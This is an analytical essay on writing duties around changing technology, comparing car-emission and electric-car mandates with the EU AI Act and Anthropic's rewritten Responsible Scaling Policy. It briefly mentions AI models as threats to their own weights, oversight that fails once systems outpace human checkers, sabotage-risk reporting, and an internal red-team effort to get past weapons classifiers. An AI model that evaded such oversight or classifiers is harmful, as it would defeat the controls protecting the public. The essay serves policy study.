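| Fixed requirement: "no more than 10" | When the legislature writes the rule | Whichever developers the legislature had in mind | 10, until someone amends the rule |
| State-of-the-art clause | When the developer has to comply | Competent developers in general | 5, and fewer as good practice improves |
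| Exception: "no more than 1, where technically feasible" | When the developer has to comply | This developer or any developer, depending on the wording | As close to 1 as is feasible, perhaps 2 |
| Technology-forcing rule with a power to extend | A future deadline | The industry, as the legislature expects it to develop | 1 by the deadline, unless officials postpone it |

A fixed requirement is the easiest to understand, but it becomes less useful as technology improves. In the example, a limit of 10 does nothing to improve the filters of developers who already miss only 5. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated, while broad principles adapt better but give developers less certainty. They recommend that regulators of the most advanced AI start mainly with principles and probably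 make them more specific over time.

Under a state-of-the-art clause, the limit falls as good practice improves, but no one has a duty to improve that practice. If every developer stopped doing research, the limit would stay at 5.

A feasibility exception can require more than good practice, but only if the legislature carefully defines whose ability counts. Asking whether any developer could do better would require every developer to match what the laboratories can do, while asking whether the particular developer could do better might excuse it because it had dismissed its researchers. It also matters who has to prove feasibility, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

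A technology-forcing rule deliberately sets a deadline for meeting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The power to extend the deadline protects companies if the forecast behind it was wrong. It also partly answers Fuller, since officials who find that nobody can comply can change the deadline openly, without punishing anyone or ignoring the law.

### The 90% cut in car emissions

The best-known technology-forcing rule concerns American cars. Under federal laws of 1965 and 1967, officials could set emission limits no stricter than existing technology could meet. In 1967, the responsible cabinet secretary complained that "the state of the art has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. A federal appeals court later quoted him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973). In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging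 that they had conspired to delay emission controls.

On 31 December 1970, a US law set emission limits for cars without waiting for the technology to meet them. It required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed (0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile), and it required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides in 1976 cars. Congress wasn't sure that carmakers could do this, so it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the 1975 limits by one year. To get the delay, a company had to show that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to find that the company had made every good-faith effort and that a delay was essential to the public interest, and it had to consider a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences.

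Five companies asked for the extra year in spring 1972. The EPA had data from 500 test cars, of which only one met both limits, and no car with a complete 1975 control system had been driven the 50,000 miles for which it would have to stay clean. The agency refused anyway, because it predicted that the companies would be able to comply by 1975. For Ford and Chrysler, it used this formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

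The EPA used a deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 at 50,000 and pass under the EPA's factor, but would emit 0.75 and fail badly under the Academy's. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalytic converter, so the EPA took the emissions of GM cars without a converter and assumed that one tested mainly on Fords would work just as well on them.

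The carmakers argued that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because engineers could keep improving their designs during the two years before production. The EPA could therefore rely on what it expected carmakers to be able to do by then. But the judges distinguished prediction from "prophecy" and held that the agency had to show its method was reliable, which it had not done. In February 1973 they sent the decision back to the EPA.

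The court also compared the harm that each mistake would do. An unnecessary delay would do modest environmental harm, since 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Wrongly refusing a delay could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. An EPA official had argued that the agency should refuse because it could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court replied that relaxing them late would punish whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cars with better emission controls were less pleasant to drive. If Ford retooled its factories and officials then relaxed the limits to help General Motors, Ford would be left selling cars that drove worse than its competitor's.

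This is a strong argument for deciding about extensions early. It also shows that asking what "the industry" can do may hide the choice of which company's ability to base a limit on. A limit based on what the leader can do may shut down its competitors, while one that the slowest company can meet wastes the leader's work.

The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), issued on 11 April, granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, with stricter limits in California. The national limits were about 63% and 56% below the 1970 levels. To meet them, manufacturers fitted most 1975 cars with catalytic converters, in which metals such as platinum turn most of these pollutants into water and carbon dioxide.

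The court had described the 1976 deadline as absolute, but Congress postponed it to 1977 during the oil crisis. The EPA then allowed another year because it feared that the converters would give off sulphuric acid, and in 1977 Congress changed the timetable again.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
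| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with later dates for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

So carmakers met the two main targets five or six years late. That is still impressive, given how little they had achieved under the earlier laws, and the converters were in mass production less than five years after Congress acted. The deadline probably accounts for much of this progress, though nobody can know how quickly the companies would have moved without it.

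Honda, then a small carmaker, had an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter in EPA tests around the end of 1972. This made it harder to believe that the limits were out of reach, though it did not prove that General Motors could get its whole range of much larger cars to meet them by 1975.

### California's zero-emission cars

California's Air Resources Board went further in 1990 by requiring the largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. Unlike Congress, the Board was a regulator that could rewrite its own rule, and did so repeatedly.

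| Year | What the Board required |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% of large carmakers' new cars from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing before 2003, but still 10% from then on |
| 1998 | Still 10%, but very clean petrol cars could make up 6 of the 10 percentage points |
| 2003 | As an alternative, 250 fuel-cell cars from the whole industry by 2008 |
| 2008 | About 7,500 zero-emission cars in 2012–2014 under that alternative, down from 25,000 |
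| 2012 | About 15% of new cars by 2025, including plug-in hybrids |
| 2022 | 35% from 2026 and 100% by 2035, including some plug-in hybrids |

The Board retreated in 1996 after a panel of battery experts advised it that advanced batteries would not be ready in commercial quantities by 1998. Carmakers promised a few thousand demonstration cars instead. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its electric EV1, then took them back and crushed most of them. Battery-electric cars did not reach 10% of new-car sales in California until around 2022, almost two decades after the original date for that share.

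Electric cars took much longer than the converter partly because the technology was further from ready. By 1972 engineers had converters that worked on test cars, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the EPA's prediction rested on known elements of existing systems. In 1990 no one had a battery that was cheap, light and durable enough for an ordinary family car. Much of the later progress came from makers of consumer electronics and from other governments' policies, which California's carmakers could hardly have planned on. The mandate also depended on buyers, because carmakers could install a converter in every car they sold but couldn't make anyone choose an electric one.

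A deadline therefore seems more promising when engineers have to refine something that already works than when they need a breakthrough. A deadline for isolating AI models more securely during testing would resemble the converter rule, while one for developing a reliable test for hidden aims would be more like California's.

The mandate partly solved the problem that worried the court in 1973. A company that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell credits to one that fell short. In early 2013, Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, which it would not have made without selling about $68 million of these credits. Credits reward the leader even when officials are lenient with other companies, though they lose value if the requirement becomes too weak. Similar credits could work for AI safeguards whose performance a regulator can measure, for example by the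 share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

The 2022 rule now faces a legal obstacle rather than a technical one. In June 2025 the federal government revoked the permission California needs to enforce it, and California sued.

### The state of the art in Article 8

The EU's AI Act ties duties to changing technology mainly through clauses that refer to the state of the art or to what is feasible. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets credit.

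Article 8 of the Act, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires these systems to meet standards on matters such as data quality and accuracy, taking into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes the European Commission's definition of that phrase from its request to the bodies that write technical standards. The state of the art is the stage technical capability has reached at a given time, based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include the latest research if that is still experimental.

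Under this definition, a developer does not have to adopt a promising technique that only two laboratories have tried. This protects developers from impossible demands, but it also gives the industry some control over its own duties, because a method becomes mandatory only after people accept it as good practice. In the case of the tugs without radios, Judge Hand refused to let a slow industry set its own standard. The Commission's definition leaves some room for a similar ruling, since good practice has to rest on science and experience as well as habit.

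The definition can also make a developer responsible for knowing about a danger before there is an accepted remedy. Gipiškis and colleagues believe that knowledge of the risks in their catalogue already belongs to the state of the art, but they label some of the countermeasures experimental.

Article 9 deals with that gap. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risks they identify "as far as technically feasible" through design, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. If a provider cannot reduce a risk any further and it is still too high, the provider must keep the system off the market. The two requirements together are therefore better than a feasibility exception alone.

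Legislators softened an impossible requirement while drafting Article 10. The Commission's 2021 proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. The final version requires this only "to the best extent possible".

### Feasibility and AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

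The exception limits how good the marking has to be, but does not generally excuse a provider from marking its output. A provider whose watermark disappears when someone crops an image still has to use a watermark, and can argue only that a more durable one was not feasible.

Whether a watermark is feasible depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A hidden signal is much easier to fit in a long video than in a ten-word sentence, which has almost no room for one. Because cost counts, a provider that claims a better watermark is infeasible should have to say whether it is impossible or only expensive.

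The EU has a voluntary code of practice to reduce this uncertainty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says that providers can show they comply by following the code. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself among the measures the code requires of these providers. Using both helps because metadata is easy to strip from a file. The code turns an open-ended standard into specific steps, which will need revising as people find ways to remove the marks.

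In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on selling AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. It also forbids selling a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. State-of-the-art safeguards are therefore inadequate if they still let too many images through.

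The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It is a conditional duty, which a developer can always obey by not releasing the system. If users later get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. A provider that runs the generator on its own servers can block those users, but one that has published the model's weights cannot.

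### Human oversight in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. What is feasible here depends mostly on human ability, so a provider may build an excellent system and still fail to meet this requirement because the person overseeing it cannot follow what it does.

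Better AI can make this duty harder to fulfil. Suppose a credit-scoring system makes mistakes on 10 of every 100 applications, and the bank employee who checks its work catches 8 of them. An improved version makes only 3 mistakes, but they are subtler and the employee catches 1. The share of mistakes that the employee catches has fallen from 80% to 33%, and 2 applicants in 100 still get the wrong decision.

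It isn't obvious that the provider has done anything wrong, since applicants are no worse off. But Article 14 requires effective oversight as well as accuracy, with good reason. If the system later develops a fault its designers did not foresee, an employee who catches only a third of mistakes is unlikely to notice it quickly.

The provider can respond by changing the system instead of the person, for example by having it list the facts behind each decision or send unusual applications to a human from the start. Article 26 also requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These measures will help only while people can still judge the system's work. If an AI system's reasoning becomes too complex for any available expert to check, a stop button will still work, but the overseer will not know when to press it. A duty that was realistic when the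 EU wrote it in 2024 could then become impossible to meet for the most capable systems, unless other AI tools can help the overseer.

### Thresholds that officials can change

As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

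A computing threshold doesn't measure danger or anyone's ability to prevent it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators like technical properties such as computing power because they are easy to define and measure, though they are often poor proxies for harm. Developers can, however, know which duties will apply before training starts, because they can estimate how much computing it will take.

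A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated, however. If the computing needed to build an equally capable model halves each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 will take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2027. It will then fall well below the threshold although it is just as dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are ordinary by then, and regulators may want to raise it to concentrate on the most advanced ones. Whether to lower or raise it depends on whether the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger or only the most advanced ones.

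Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, without a new law. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

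California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature. Among other factors, it must consider whether a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, that a definition will cover it.

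California's officials must review the definitions each year but cannot change them. The Commission can change its threshold but does not have to review it every year. An outdated number could therefore stay in place in California if the legislature ignores the officials' advice, or in the EU if the Commission does not review it. An agency that had to review the number each year and could change it would be less likely to fall behind, though legislators should still be able to block its changes.

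### The postponement of 2026

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Six days before the first of these dates, a new EU regulation came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the regulation did not suspend duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models. The rules on marking AI output still took effect in August 2026, although systems already on the market had four more months to comply.

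The official reason was that technical standards were late. These standards turn general requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into tests and procedures, and a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. Guidance and national enforcement bodies were late too. According to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, the second deadline it had missed.

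Compliance was still possible, because following the standards is optional and a provider could have met the requirements without them. But the provider would have had trouble finding out whether it had done enough, just as Vranas's chess player can be able to win without knowing it. It might also have paid for work that later turned out to be unnecessary. Fuller held that laws should be clear as well as possible to obey, and the lack of clarity was the more serious problem here. The providers were not at fault, because the EU had set a deadline that depended on its own institutions and on standards bodies, both of which were late.

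The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. Raposo's underlying objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing a deadline does not make an excessive requirement easier to meet.

How far this is right depends on what prevents providers from complying. If they mainly lack standards, 16 months may well be enough to supply them. If they couldn't meet a requirement even with good standards, they still won't be able to meet it in December 2027 unless the technology improves. The wording of Articles 8 to 10 already ties the requirements to what providers can do, so they are unlikely to be impossible to meet. Article 14 is the most likely exception, since people will not become much better at overseeing AI by December 2027.

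The delay has costs as well. A provider that had prepared for August 2026 was in much the same position as Ford in 1973, having spent money on a deadline that officials moved at the last moment. And the requirements generally do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the provider significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool released in October 2026 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Now it can stay exempt for years, and its provider has a reason not to improve it too much. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

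The Commission originally proposed something closer to the review clauses discussed earlier. The duties would have applied six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty but means the duties will apply whether or not the standards exist. If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own technical specifications. If it doesn't, the EU will have to postpone the duties again or leave national authorities with Fuller's choice between punishing companies unfairly and ignoring the law.

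## How company safety frameworks changed when future safeguards looked out of reach

The EU needed a new regulation to postpone its high-risk duties, but an AI company can usually change safety rules it wrote itself with a board vote, including when a safeguard it promised starts to look impossible or just very expensive. The company also forecasts what its models will be able to do, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has complied.

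The longest record of such changes comes from Anthropic, which published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has explained each change since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks.

### If-then commitments

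The early frameworks relied on if-then commitments, which have this form:

*If a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, or work stops.*

This duty is conditional, so a developer can meet it either by building the safeguard or by holding the model back. The developer doesn't have to predict when a model will reach X, but it must be able to tell that one has, and it must describe Y, perhaps years before anyone has built it.

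Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had already expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would have recognised the danger by then and would help, so the policy depended on predictions about politics as well as technology.

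The ASL-3 commitment worked fairly well. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its newest model was unlikely to help people with little training make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy (Karnofsky 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Many teams had to cooperate, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to treat the work as optional.

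If a safeguard was late, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete it.

### The sixfold buffer

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to look ahead by repeating its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed should need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. If a model trained with 1 unit passed, Anthropic could expect the capability not to appear below 6 units, and it would test again by 4.

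To comply, Anthropic had to predict the abilities of models it had not yet trained, and it found it couldn't do so reliably. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". In October 2024 it replaced the number with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect test results.

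Anthropic really could not tell how large its safety margin was, and it admitted this openly. But a company in that position could compensate by testing more often. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. The change may well have made each test better, but it also gave a model more time to improve between tests.

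### The next level's tests

The original policy also committed Anthropic to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025, Anthropic replaced this promise with one to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so the original promise added unnecessary complexity. It did not say that defining the tests was impossible.

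In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 duties fell due, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who try to steal a model. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant this protection, since misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the safeguards than from a theft. Karnofsky has since written that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons could be true, but only the first implies that Anthropic lost nothing by dropping the protection. If the protection was necessary but out of reach, the risk remained.

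### The split of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much bigger change. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own.

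The table shows part of the division in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
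| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security around RAND's Level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour | The same argument for leading states, malicious employees and the AI models themselves |

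RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of a model's weights by the attackers it can stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, and Level 3 stops criminal gangs and malicious insiders. Level 4 stops ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 stops those agencies' top-priority operations.

Although Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, Williams and Freund point out that it reversed its starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones only if competitors have them or it has a clear lead.

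### Which reasons concern ability

Anthropic and Karnofsky gave several reasons for the rewrite, and only some of them are claims that Anthropic was unable to do something.

Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that Level 5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a claim of inability, but only about what a company can do alone and at present. According to Williams and Freund, the security standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was Level 4, so the impossibility of Level 5 does not explain the change. Anthropic had never defined what ASL-5 would require.

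Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. His claim is therefore that the safeguard is impossible without slowing down, and Anthropic can change the speed of development.

Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument assumes that Anthropic can pause and concludes that the result would be worse. It may be correct, but it depends on a forecast of what competitors and governments would do. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

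Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic therefore could not know whether it had crossed a threshold. It could still act without being sure, as it had when it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but it did not have strong enough evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

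Anthropic had expected governments to do more as the dangers became clearer, but American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This is a soft constraint on what developers and governments can achieve together, and Anthropic could try to change it by campaigning for regulation.

### Pressure not to find a threshold crossed

Karnofsky's most original reason is that a very demanding duty puts pressure on the people who decide whether it applies. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

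A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has, and the company says nothing, the company will eventually lose 100. If the company declares the threshold crossed, it avoids that loss but has to pay for whatever the declaration requires, which costs D. It gains from making the declaration only if:

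100*q* > D

If a declaration requires safeguards costing 10, the company should make it whenever *q* is above 10%. If it requires a pause costing 80, the company gains from making it only when *q* is above 80%. So when *q* is 50%, the company would declare and add safeguards under the milder rule, but under the stricter rule it would not declare and would neither pause nor add safeguards.

Officials who enforce an impossible law face Fuller's choice, but a company that judges itself can avoid that choice by not finding that the duty applies. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because asking for one more test may be enough when the evidence is ambiguous.

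Anthropic's old policy left much room for judgement. It set a threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The rewrite then removed the threshold and the duty that came with it.

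Anthropic's remedy was to reduce what a company would lose by making a declaration. Another remedy is to leave declarations to an outside evaluator who has access to the evidence. An evaluator who would lose nothing from a pause would have much less reason to wait for certainty. Version 3.0 also included a limited form of this second remedy. It required outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but only when a report covered the most capable models and the company had removed important information from the public version.

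### The case against the rewrite

The obvious objection is that Anthropic could always have paused. It had promised to have certain safeguards or stop, so the difficulty of the safeguards was never enough to release it from that promise. Karnofsky's account supports the critics, since he names a pause as one way to comply and then argues that it would be a bad idea. "Ought implies can" therefore doesn't excuse Anthropic. The company has to show that breaking the commitment would do more good than keeping it, and people who break promises for that reason are often wrong to do so, though it is a very common reason.

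Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic, or decided that stricter laws could wait, because the company had said it would pause if it had to. Such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep. If the company can rewrite it at that point, then a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders wanted one.

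Anthropic can answer that the policy had contained an escape clause from the beginning. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it also had to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. The commitment was therefore never unconditional, but the clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking it.

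Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. But he thinks it was a mistake to treat the first policy as untouchable, because a firm commitment prevents a company from doing the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. If they didn't, it can prevent the company from doing the right thing, or lead staff to satisfy the wording of a rule that no longer makes sense.

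He doubts that a voluntary policy would make any leading developer pause alone for long, so he sees little harm in admitting this. He also rejects the idea that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all of them stop. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expects that most people would dismiss a unilateral pause as a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

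He says Anthropic changed its commitments when it did because the old ones were distorting its work every day, and because abandoning them at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to competitors. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about car emissions when it preferred an early decision on the deadline to a late one. This is a good reason to announce the change before the safeguards fall due, but it doesn't show what the new commitments should be.

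Karnofsky's replies seem strongest on measurement and weakest on reliance. Even if the rewrite was justified, people who had acted on the old promise were worse off, and Anthropic may have had a duty to make up for that. It could have offered a replacement commitment that was equally hard to escape. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for every release above a certain level of capability.

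Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own views, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a commitment it will not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely. But they also expect that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework".

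### Goals that a company expects to meet

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. The policy's history fits the comparison. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard, much as carmakers managed to adopt the catalytic converter, but protection against state-backed attackers looked out of reach, as electric cars had under California's mandate.

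One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to develop an internal method of getting past its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers, one at least as effective as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. When Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October.

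A goal of this kind can, but need not, create a dynamic duty. Anthropic calls its goals "not hard commitments", and says only that it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot achieve them. A company that sets goals according to what it expects to achieve may also stop considering what would be enough. The industry recommendations partly guard against this because, like an ideal theory, they give a standard that anyone can compare with what Anthropic has done.

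### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still commits to delay its work in some situations, mostly those involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
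| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to. The first two commitments also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret work, so Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is unsure.

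The second commitment is weaker than an offer to pause if the others do. Suppose all five leading developers adopted it. If four already had strong safeguards, the fifth would have to catch up. But if none had them, none would have to act, because each would be waiting for evidence that the others had gone first. The two surgeons who would rather play golf would be in the same position if each promised to come to the hospital once the other was operating.

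OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dealt with both problems differently in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 kept the strict if-then form for its highest danger level, "Critical". OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also had to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

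Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was closer to what Anthropic adopted a year later. In it, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they do little for society unless every relevant developer uses them, and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic was therefore not the first to make its safeguards depend on its competitors' conduct, though it had more earlier commitments to withdraw.

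### Expecting a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two routes. A model can meet it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic must *observe or expect* progress at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster of the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.
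2. It must be plausible that much of the increase comes from AI doing the research, and not from extra staff or computing power.
3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate requires much more than doubling a year's growth, because improvements multiply. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. A doubled rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). METR's figure of 1.97 times the normal rate would correspond to about 76-fold growth, and few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to distinguish the two.

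Anthropic has struggled to word the threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but other factors, such as a chip shortage, kept overall progress steady.

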